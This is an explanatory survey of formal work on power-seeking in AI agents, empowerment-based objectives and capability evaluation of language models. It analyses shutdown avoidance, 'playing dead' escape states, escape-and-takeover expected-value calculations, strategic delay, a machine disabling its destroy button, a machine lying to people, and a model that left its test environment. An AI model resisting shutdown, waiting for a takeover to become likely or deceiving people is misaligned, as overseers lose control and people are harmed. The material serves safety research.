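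Here the prediction depends on the agent's limits. In Montezuma's Revenge, the temple always has more rooms than the one the agent starts in, but the agent tends to leave only once its algorithm can find what is in the others. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be generally more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many different tasks. In 2022 they thought training an agent wasn't yet dangerous, because agents could not learn action sequences complex enough to resist shutdown. Whether that is still true of a given system can only be determined by testing it.

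The same reasoning applies to a planner that knows only some of its options, if we count just those. So the partly informed agent with 10^(10^10) actions usually takes the first branch, which counts as seeking power by its own score but not by POWER.

### Goals that fit the training

Counting every permutation equally does not account for training, which is supposed to rule out most goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that training does not rule out. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

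This set can include goals that nobody intended. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. The training rewards don't depend on the new states, so swapping the rewards of two new states gives another goal that fits the training equally well. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits discounted, is above 1. Then whenever shutdown is the best choice, swapping its reward with that state's makes carrying on better. With n such states, the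 agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, or 90% if n is 9.

The discount rate affects how many states qualify. If the agent enters a state on its fifth step and stays there, the discounted number of visits is γ⁴/(1 − γ). This is 6.6 at γ = 0.9 but 0.125 at γ = 0.5, so the state would not qualify for a short-sighted agent.

The result rests on several strong assumptions. The agent has to learn a goal, and training has to pick that goal at random from the ones that fit its training. Once in the new situation, the agent must be unable to reach any state from training. It also has to pursue its goal optimally, so the result relaxes the assumption about which goal the agent has but not the one about its skill.

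Rewards also can't be negative, and this restriction matters. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes an agent from earlier work whose reward is 0 in the shutdown state and negative everywhere else. If it knows its environment and acts optimally, it shuts down as soon as it can.

### When an agent that shuts down keeps doing so

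Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that shuts down will still do so if its environment changes slightly. They prove one theorem for nearly optimal policies and another for fixed policies, such as a language model that has finished training.

The first theorem applies when every policy within ε of optimal reaches a safe state, such as being off, in at most N steps on average. If a new environment is similar enough, every policy within ε/2 of optimal in that environment will reach a safe state in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two states are similar if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves similar.

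The theorem also requires that no unsafe state closely resemble a safe one. Suppose the new environment has a state that is just like Off, except that the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping at each step. Adding this state changes the environment very little. But if every route to Off leads there instead, the agent will be running again after 1,000 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead" and prove that, in an example of this kind, no nearly optimal policy ever reaches a safe state.

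This theorem can't be used to certify a robot that shuts down only because it hasn't learned to block its off-switch. If blocking the switch were the better plan, some nearly optimal policy would block it, and the original environment wouldn't meet the theorem's first condition.

The second theorem can apply to such a robot, as long as its policy stays fixed and small changes in its inputs cause only small changes in its behaviour. For a small enough change in the environment, the chance of eventually reaching a safe state falls by less than

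K/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (size of the change)

Here K is the number of safe states, and λ is roughly the chance that an agent on its way to safety does not arrive at the next step. With one safe state, the multiplier is 6 if λ is 0.5 but 10,100 if λ is 0.99. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for agents that take a long time to shut down. The size of the change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues accept that the changes their theorem allows may be too small to be useful.

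Both theorems count an agent as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and then shuts down. A more capable model may also get better at telling tests from real use. Inputs that look alike to its developers would then be far apart in its internal representations, but developers could measure that distance.

These results are compatible with Krakovna and Kramar's, because an agent may keep shutting down in an environment that has hardly changed but avoid shutdown in an entirely new one.

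### What the theorems leave out

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the theorems fall far short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity. That conclusion requires agents to pursue power far enough to take control from people permanently. It is not enough that power would help with many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad cares about other things too.

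Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. Most arrangements of letters aren't words, but someone who can spell will still write words. Designers may be much worse at choosing goals than writers are at spelling, but counting permutations doesn't show this, so it needs a separate argument.

Thorstad also objects that the agents in the models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. In a later paper, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and explained why this would be wrong. The answer is evidence that GPT-4o understood the moral reasons, but not that it would act on them if it had the chance. Thorstad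 treats understanding and motivation as separate questions.

Turner and Tadepalli's results answer part of this objection, because they don't require agents to maximize reward. But in the decision rules they cover, a moral scruple can affect the agent's choice only through the utility function, and permuting that function moves the scruple to another outcome.

Thorstad also reports a result by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that, if we assume little about the designers, agents tend to pursue only a few instrumental goals: keeping their options open, keeping their current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. None of these amounts to seeking power over people. For example, a robot that avoids the Off state keeps its options open without controlling anyone.

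Gallow also objects, in a passage Tarsney quotes, that if power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition, and saying so is uninteresting. For limited agents, the claim that more options are useful is not trivial, because it can be false. For example, an agent with time to press only a few unlabelled buttons can do worse at its old goals when someone adds more buttons.

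### Positions that nothing can rank

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about a perfect maximizer if we know nothing about its goals. If a position would help the agent further any goal it might have, as extra money or computing power might, then every maximizer that cares about the outcome at all will prefer that position and accept at least a small risk to reach it. But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others.

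Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might value three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. It prefers the first position, where it is guaranteed a value of 1, because its expected value in the second is only 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 1/3 in the first position and 1/2 in the second, so it prefers the second.

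Tarsney uses cases like this to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. We also need to know something about their likely goals.

The agent's limits are another unknown. Suppose the agent that is easy to please can recognise one good outcome but can't tell which of the other three is bad. In the first position, it has to rule out one of those three at random, which gives it 7/9 on average. In the second, it can raise the probability of the outcome it recognises, which still gives it 5/6. It now prefers the second position, even though its goal is the same.

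These problems matter less if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A perfect maximizer can do no better, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Predictions of power-seeking are therefore most reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. The theory predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other good options.

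### The chance of success and the cost of failure

Tarsney leaves open how often an agent would seek power if it had only a limited chance of success and would pay a high price for failure. In a simple model we can work this out. Suppose that if an agent does nothing unusual, it gets an outcome worth x. If it seizes control, it can choose the best of n other outcomes. All these values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the agent loses a share c of x. With M for the value of the best of the n other outcomes, a maximizer makes the attempt if

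p × M + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × x > x

Over all possible goals, this happens with probability

n/(n + 1) × p/(p + c(1 − p))

The first factor is the same n/(n + 1) as in the theorems, and the second is the correction for risk. With nine other outcomes, the share of goals for which the agent makes the attempt is:

| Chance of success | Failure costs nothing | Failure costs a tenth of x | Failure costs everything |
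|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 9% |
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.9% |

An agent that will almost certainly fail still has a reason to try if it loses nothing by failing. But if it would lose everything, the share of goals that give it a reason to try falls in proportion to its chance of success. A measure based on the optimal policy can miss this difference, because that policy may always succeed by using a sequence of moves that no real agent would find.

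The classic argument that a misaligned AI would take over the world depends on the AI being so capable that it could do so easily and in many different ways. Almost any goal would then give it some reason to take over, and if it were averse to lying or killing, it could look for a way that involved neither. If takeover is difficult, the AI has to weigh what it could gain against how well things are already going, what it would have to do along the way, and what would happen if people caught it, so it might or might not decide to try.

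Suppose the agent in the box again scores 0.5 if it stays inside and 0.9 if it gets out, but now scores 0 if it tries to escape and fails. It should try only if its plan works more than about 56% of the time, which is 0.5 divided by 0.9. Trying has an expected score of 0.72 with a plan that works 80% of the time, but only 0.45 with one that works half the time, in which case the agent should stay inside.

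The agent's choice depends on how likely it thinks its plan is to work. If the plan works 20% of the time but the agent believes the figure is 80%, it will try to escape and average only 0.18. Such mistakes are likely when an agent compares many plans using noisy estimates, because the plan that looks best is usually one it has overrated. An agent's limitations can therefore make it try to gain power more often, even if it succeeds less often.

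An agent that expects to improve also has a reason to delay. If its plan works 60% of the time today but will work 95% of the time after more practice, trying now is worth 0.54 and trying later about 0.86. It does better to wait unless the delay has serious drawbacks or someone is likely to intervene. Its good behaviour in the meantime would be weak evidence of what it will do later.

Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. One could say the same of the 9% in the table. But these percentages are for goals drawn at random, so they aren't estimates of the risk from any actual system.

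### Which verdicts survive

The prediction that agents avoid shutdown holds up best. An agent that is off has only one option, however clever it is, so a few lasting alternatives are enough for most permutations to favour staying on. The tendency is stronger when the agent can reach more alternatives. A robot that can reach all 1,000 rooms avoids Off in at least 1,000 of every 1,001 permutations. If it can find only three rooms, the guarantee falls to three in four. If it moves at random through the ten junctions, it nearly always ends up in Off, whatever its goal.

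Predictions about risky attempts to gain power weaken more, because they depend on the agent's chance of success as well as on the options it would gain. If an agent would make the attempt for 90% of goals when success is certain, it would do so for only 9% when it has a 10% chance of success and would lose everything if it failed.

Comparisons between two positions that both leave the agent running can reverse, as they do for the two branches and for the agent that can't recognise a bad outcome. To predict which way such a comparison will go, we need to know which options the agent can find and use, not only that it is limited. The result can also change as the agent learns. If the partly informed agent discovered how to reach C and D, it would take the second branch for most goals, and we would predict the wrong branch from its earlier choices.

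## Measuring human power with human limits built in

The people around an AI system have limits too, and these matter most when designers ask the system to protect or increase human power. Suppose a machine that runs an office building replaces every door handle with a keypad, sets a 30-digit code and tells nobody. Some sequence of key presses still opens each door, so people's power would stay about the same under a measure based on their best possible policies. A machine trained to keep that measure high would have no reason to share the code. The measure would also count people as able to use an off-switch whose password nobody knows.

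### From goals to a score

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a score that includes human limits from the start. The machine calculates it from a model of the world, without guessing what each person actually wants:

1. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the office door is open. The list of possible goals must be broad enough that every course of events fulfils at least one.
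2. For each goal, the machine works out how good each action looks to the person. The person has beliefs about what other people will do, which may be wrong, and expects the machine to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out.
3. The person acts partly from habit and partly on these estimates, with some noise.
4. The machine calculates the chance V(g) that a person who acts this way reaches goal g. Here it uses its own real plans and its best estimate of what other people will do.
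5. It combines the chances for all the goals into one number.

In the third step, the person takes action a with probability

P(a) = ν × habit(a) + (1 − ν) × e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Q(a) is the person's own estimate of the chance of success after action a, and ν is the share of behaviour that comes from habit. The rationality parameter β controls the noise. At β = 0 the person's deliberate choices are random, and as β grows they approach the best choice by the person's own estimates. Together, the second and third steps give a goal-to-policy function for a person.

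The final score is

Power = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all goals. An exponent ζ above 1 makes unreliable success count for less. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, partly because it makes the scale symmetric. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes at will scores log₂ k bits. Someone who gets one of the k outcomes at random, whatever they do, scores −log₂ k.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive this formula from axioms and allow any model of human behaviour as an input, including one based on habit and noise. Under one axiom, moving some chance of success from a harder goal to an easier one raises the score, so a person with a 0.9 chance at one goal and 0.5 at another has more power than a person with 0.7 at both.

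### Two buttons and two goals

A visitor wants either tea or coffee, and a machine has one button for each. If she always presses the correct button, her power is log₂(1² + 1²), or 1 bit. Now suppose β = 1 and she has no habits. The correct button looks certain to work and the other looks certain to fail, so she presses the correct one with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73. Her power is then log₂(0.73² + 0.73²), or about 0.10 bits.

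| Situation | Chance of success for each goal | Power (bits) | Information from button to drink (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled buttons, perfect chooser | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled buttons, β = 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Labelled buttons, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Unlabelled buttons | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Swapped labels that she trusts, β = 1 | 0.27 | −2.79 | 1 |
| Machine always makes tea | 1 for tea, 0 for coffee | 0 | 0 |

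The last column gives the mutual information between the button and the drink if she wants tea as often as coffee. As with the miswired lift, wrong labels don't lower it.

Habits also lower the score. If she presses the tea button out of habit one time in five and otherwise chooses with β = 1, her chances of getting the drink she wants are 0.78 for tea and 0.58 for coffee, and her power falls to −0.06 bits.

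### What a machine would do to raise the score

The table shows why such a machine would label its buttons and keep its word. If it secretly plans which drink each button produces, the visitor expects the worst from both and presses one at random. A binding commitment rules out the worst case, so she can choose. Heitzig and Potham admit they assume this much caution to give the machine a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic.

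The machine can also gain by helping people think. If β depends on the situation, moving someone from a noisy room to a quiet one might raise it. Heitzig and Potham expect the machine to share useful information and teach skills too, though they haven't tested this.

More options don't always increase power. If each button serves a different goal, power is highest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) buttons, which is 19 when β = 3 and ζ = 2. The visitor then has 2.4 bits of power, although she presses the right button only 53% of the time. With 100 buttons she would have 1.5 bits, while someone who always chose correctly would have 6.6. The formula assumes that every extra button is equally distracting, which is doubtful if the buttons are in alphabetical order.

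In another example, a person makes a mistake one time in ten, both when giving an order and when confirming it. The machine starts again if the order and confirmations disagree. It does what the person wants 90% of the time without confirmation, 98.8% if it asks once and 99.9% if it asks twice, but each question takes time. With γ = 0.99 for the person, the machine asks twice in the 2025 version. In the 2026 version it asks once, because that version also discounts for the delay in the final, successful round.

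Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small grid, where a locked door blocked a simulated person and every open square was a possible goal. In all five training runs, the machine learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the score can produce helpful behaviour without a stated goal, but not that the model of human limits fits real people. The 2026 version adds proofs but no new experiment.

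Some other predictions are less reassuring. A machine that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons usually leaves the pause button on but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would end its help for good. In one calculation, people have the equivalent of 100 options with the machine's help and would press each working button 1% of the time. The machine then disables the destroy button no matter how little people would lose without the machine. If they would press that button only 0.1% of the time, the machine leaves it on, provided they would still have at least about 92 options without the machine. Whether people can get rid of the machine therefore depends on its own estimate of how useful it is.

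### Comparing the world with the AI on and off

Alexander Turner has proposed a simpler test that also uses people's actual policies. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if turning it on doesn't leave people worse off for any of them:

V(on; g, pol(g)) ≥ V(off; g, pol(g)) for every goal g in the set

Here pol(g) is the policy people would really follow for goal g, and V is the value they would get given what the AI does.

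A calculator passes the test for almost any goal, while an AI that turns everything into paperclips fails for almost any goal except making paperclips. But if people were intelligent enough to stop the paperclip AI easily, it might pass, since turning it on would hardly affect what they could achieve. An AI that real people can't control could therefore pass a test based on what perfect people could do. Manipulation also counts as a failure, because a shopping assistant that gets a customer to buy blue shoes whatever colour she wanted obstructs most of her possible preferences.

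Turner's test applies to each goal separately, while in Heitzig and Potham's score a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. Suppose a machine raises the visitor's chance of tea from 0.73 to 1 but lowers her chance of coffee to 0.5. Her power rises from 0.10 to 0.32 bits on Heitzig and Potham's score, but the machine is obstructive for coffee under Turner's test.

This standard is so strict that almost anything an AI does will hinder some odd goal, so someone has to decide which goals count. The result also depends on what would happen with the AI off. An AI that kills everyone meets the standard if another AI would otherwise have done the same. Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about safety, not as a method for training an AI, and accepts that nobody can work out the human policy.

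### Assistants that raise people's empowerment

An assistant can be trained to increase people's empowerment without a list of their goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, estimated a person's control by simulating random actions and measuring how much the final states varied. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, object that increasing this estimate doesn't necessarily help people reach their goals. They instead use *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between a person's action and a later state, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. Their assistant outperformed earlier ones in a grid with obstacles, and the method also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

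Effective empowerment doesn't assume that people act perfectly, but it also doesn't measure whether they get what they want. The last column of the drinks table shows the visitor's effective empowerment, which is the same for guessing as for perfect choice. If she always wants tea and always gets it, her effective empowerment is zero. Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and people's average reward over long horizons. Their proof assumes that people already tend to choose actions with higher reward and that their possible goals cover the states evenly.

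Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. They reasoned that writing predictable code gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real decision comes up. For each training example, they took the longest piece of the programmer's next text to which a language model assigned a high enough probability.

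Eighteen people tested the assistant against an untrained version of the same model, without being told which was which. The untrained version was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion (a token is a word or part of one).

| Result | Assistant trained to empower | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | About 208 | About 333 |
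| Average characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People seem to have liked an assistant that left decisions to them, but these figures don't show that they could achieve more with it. The evidence for that is from a simulated programmer, whose success rate on hard problems was on average 192% higher than with an assistant trained on ordinary completions. All the tests used programming-contest problems, which can differ a lot from everyday code.

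An assistant that empowers one person can disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small random grids with movable boxes. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, one trained to raise the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.

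The highest rate, 96%, came from an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander. An assistant with the same abilities that maximized the user's empowerment had the lowest rate, 27%. Yang and colleagues suggest the second assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because its calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random. They also tried maximizing the sum of the two people's empowerment. This helped the bystander in about half of the layouts where the original assistant had done harm, but significantly reduced the user's reward.

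Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. In the simplest version, the score for a group is

Group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−power)

where the sum runs over its members. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain for the other can make up for the loss. They haven't tested this rule on a case like the bystander's.

### When the machine misjudges people

A model of human limits can be wrong, and using an accurate one can still be condescending. With an exponent of 2, a machine that always makes tea scores higher than one with two labelled buttons if the visitor would press the right button less than 71% of the time, which happens when β is below about 0.88.

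Suppose her real β is 3, but the machine estimates it at 0.5. It scores the labelled buttons at −0.37 bits and always making tea at 0, so it will probably take away the buttons, which are worth 0.86 bits to her at her real β. Once the buttons are gone, the machine also stops getting evidence that would correct its estimate.

One reply is that every measure of human power needs some model of people, even if the model assumes they are perfect. A machine may give people choices they can't understand if it overestimates them, or take away choices they could use if it underestimates them. Designers could therefore look for actions that do well across a range of assumptions about people's abilities. For example, the machine could keep the labelled buttons and add a third button that lets the machine choose the drink. Turner similarly suggests trying to prove that an AI is non-obstructive under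 conservative assumptions about how intelligent people are.

A lower exponent would also make the score less paternalistic. At 1.1, the labelled buttons score higher as long as the visitor presses the right one more than about 53% of the time. A lower exponent puts less weight on reliability, so the choice of exponent is partly a moral one.

Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour, and call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. The list of possible goals needs the same scrutiny, because if it includes a thousand kinds of holiday but only one kind of job, the machine will give much more weight to holidays.

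### Skills people could still learn

A score based on present skill undervalues options that people could learn to use, such as a library card for someone who can't read yet. To address this, Heitzig and Potham propose that the machine maximize a discounted total of power over time, not just power today. The card then counts if the machine's model predicts that the person will learn to read.

Suppose a ten-day course would raise the visitor's β from 1 to 3, but she can't choose her drink while it lasts. In the simplest version of the long-term score, each day contributes −2^(−power), which is −0.94 with her present skill, −1 during the course and −0.55 afterwards. The course is worthwhile if the machine's daily discount factor γ is above about 0.82. But if the machine models β as fixed, it will never recommend the course.

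A machine can also raise people's success today in a way that leaves them less able to manage alone. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants for a related problem by giving them questions from simulated students who want guidance without the answer. An assistant scores well if it helps with the background and lets the student work out the rest. To discourage dependence, Heitzig and Potham suggest having the machine assume that it might break down at any step, which would make the skills people keep afterward worth more.

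### Changing people to raise the score

A machine could also raise the score by changing how people think or what they believe, instead of changing their surroundings. Persuading the visitor to want tea would not raise it, because the score covers all her possible goals, not only her current one.

Heitzig and Potham give an example in which the machine raises group power by lying. Two people each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4, and if neither does, with probability 1/6. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other always succeeds. With accurate beliefs about each other, one cooperates and the other doesn't. If the machine convinces each person that the other won't cooperate, both cooperate, since 1/3 is better than 1/6. Both then succeed with probability 3/4, and group power is higher because the weaker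 person's chance of success has risen from 1/3.

Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's total power. As a possible remedy, they suggest penalizing the machine for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the machine predicts they will do. That would discourage this kind of lie, but not drugging people without their consent to make them more rational.

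The score can also conflict with what people freely choose. In another example, the machine can give someone a pill that causes a permanent coma. If the person has the equivalent of 100 options while awake, the machine provides the pill only if they have less than about a one-in-a-million chance of taking it at any given step. Few people would object to this restriction, but the same reasoning applies to any decision that permanently narrows someone's options, such as taking religious vows.

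The 2026 version mentions a more modest use of the score, in which the machine does what people ask as long as their long-term power doesn't fall. Such a machine would have less reason to try to improve anyone, but it might still refuse to help someone who wanted to take the vows.

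## Estimating the abilities of trained AI systems by testing them

Scoring an AI system's power with a bounded measure requires knowing what the system can do. Nobody can yet work this out from the billions of numbers in a trained network, so researchers give the system tasks and see how well it does.

A success is strong evidence. If a language model repairs a program, then at least one policy it can follow repairs that program. A failure shows much less, because the model might have succeeded with clearer instructions or more time. Test results therefore give a lower bound on ability, while an optimal-policy measure gives an upper bound:

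tested score ≤ score with the best available set-up ≤ score of the optimal policy

Test scores are uncertain estimates of an agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds on its only attempt may have a success rate of just 5%, since one in 20 such agents would succeed on the first try. By the same standard, 30 successes in 30 attempts indicate a success rate of about 90% or more, and 30 failures in 30 attempts are compatible with any rate up to about 10%.

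### Bringing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training or computing time that testers use to bring out what a system can do. Each of these can change the policy the system follows, so each is a further input to its goal-to-policy function. For example, in Anthropic's tests, a function for searching large tool libraries made Claude models more accurate without changing the models themselves.

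A small change in memory can matter even more. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) altered a simulated shopping site so that a model acting as administrator had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in. OpenAI's GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its own previous response, but failed to log in when it couldn't. A tester who tried only the version without memory would have concluded that GPT-4o couldn't get into the administrator's panel.

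Testers also need to limit how they elicit a model's abilities. Almost any model could open the safe with 10,000 possible codes if the prompt contained the right one, so taking the best result over all possible prompts would repeat the problem of the winning lottery ticket. Further training raises the same difficulty because, although a few examples may bring out a method that the model already learned, months of practice may teach it a new one.

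How much help a tester should give a model depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone who asks what a customer could get out of the model this month should try good prompts and common tools. Someone worried about thieves who copy the model and retrain it in a data centre has to allow for much more than prompts and tools.

### How much influence language models have

Song and colleagues also estimated the models' effective empowerment, the measure of influence that Myers and colleagues used for people. Effective empowerment can't be higher than ordinary empowerment.

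Estimating from text is difficult because the same state can be described in many ways. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" mean the same thing, but a program that counts different observations would treat them as two states. Song and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to convert descriptions into short lists of numbers and to identify which later observations fit which actions. They tested the method in a grid with boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. When they varied the wording, the typical error in the grid was 0.05 bits with their method and 0.30 bits with direct counting.

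Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Giving the model its last three responses instead of none raised the Tower of Hanoi figure from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

Song and colleagues then made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or disks without changing the rules. The models' effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, a loss of control that the maximum alone would not have shown. Their average reward also fell.

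In more realistic tests, effective empowerment was less reliably linked to reward. Four models carried out tasks on four kinds of simulated website. On three of them, effective empowerment rose with reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 (1 would mean that the two always rise together). The fourth, a shopping site, showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the models could reach the right pages but then had to reason about prices. The correlation across all the websites was only 0.39.

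Effective empowerment can also count influence outside the test environment. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did poorly on a simulated copy of Reddit, yet its effective empowerment was about as high as that of two OpenAI models. In 40% of its runs, it had left the copy for outside websites, such as the real Reddit. Song and colleagues consider this score inflated. It does overstate the model's skill at the task, but a model that can reach the open internet has influence that its testers didn't intend.

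The other result is harder to defend. In a customer-service test where models passed only 3% to 7% of tasks, the estimator gave smaller versions of Qwen higher scores than larger ones. The smaller models had invented various invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, and the estimator counted this as influence.

The estimates are also imprecise. When a model typed a valid username or password, the action scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 bits for an invalid one. The true quantity can't be negative, so part of the difference comes from the approximation.

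### Ability and the tendency to use it

A model may also do badly because it doesn't make full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this separately:

Goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, so it can average out most of the error.

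To find out what the model could achieve, Everitt and colleagues first ask it only to estimate the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate building 10,000 towers with errors of that size, always picking the two blocks that look tallest.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest average 17.5 cm. If the model's measuring skill would let it average 17.3 cm but its towers average 16.7 cm, it gains 1.7 cm over random choice out of the 2.3 cm its skill allows, so its goal-directedness is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. Its towers average 0.8 cm shorter than a perfect builder's, with 0.2 cm due to limited skill and 0.6 cm due to not fully using the skill it has.

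Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when measuring was its whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so.

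Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it scored far below what its skill at measuring would allow.

One could object that keeping up careful measurement during a larger job is a separate ability, which these models lacked. Everitt and colleagues partly answer this objection. They found that the models nearly always understood how to combine the steps, and that longer text didn't explain the drop. It is still hard to tell a missing ability from an unused one, as it was with Lehrer's person who can't bring themselves to take a red sweet. The estimate of how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities also comes from a test, so it is a lower bound. A model that is careless even when measuring is its only task will therefore appear more goal-directed than it is.

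The bounded version of POWER uses the policy the model would actually follow, so it would count the 16.7 cm. That is the right figure for predicting what the model will do in the same set-up. The 17.3 cm is more useful for estimating what the model could do if a new prompt or more training made it persist.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate on single attempts can also misrepresent what an agent can do reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions come in families of four closely related versions.

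The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on one try, and all five reached 100% when they needed only one success in four tries. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 86%. One weaker model scored nearly 99% when it needed only one success but under 19% when it had to be consistent. These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

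Which success rate matters for power depends on what happens after a failure. If attempts are independent, the chances are:

| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in ten tries | Ten successes in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | Almost 100% | 74% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | Almost 0 |

Jaster's account of ability requires a high enough success rate, but the required rate would have to vary with the task. An agent guessing a password on a system that allows unlimited tries needs to succeed only once, while a surgeon's assistant needs to succeed every time.

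The attempts may not be independent, however. A model that scores 97% might fail 3% of the time on every question, or it might always fail on the same 3% of questions. More tries help only in the first case. More computing time also helps with some weaknesses more than others. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning improved results there much less than on text. Giving a model more time to think would therefore reveal more of its ability to reason than of its ability to see.

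### A safety judgement based on limited abilities

Estimates of ability already support judgements about real risks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from that report and called their review relatively lightweight.

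An argument that relies on a system's abilities being limited needs an upper bound on them, but tests supply lower bounds. To estimate an upper bound, testers have to elicit as much ability as they can, find that the system still fails, and leave a margin for whatever they missed. They can't do this once a model passes every test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's document, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability have saturated, which means that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Such results show that the models can do at least what the tests require, but not how much more they can do.

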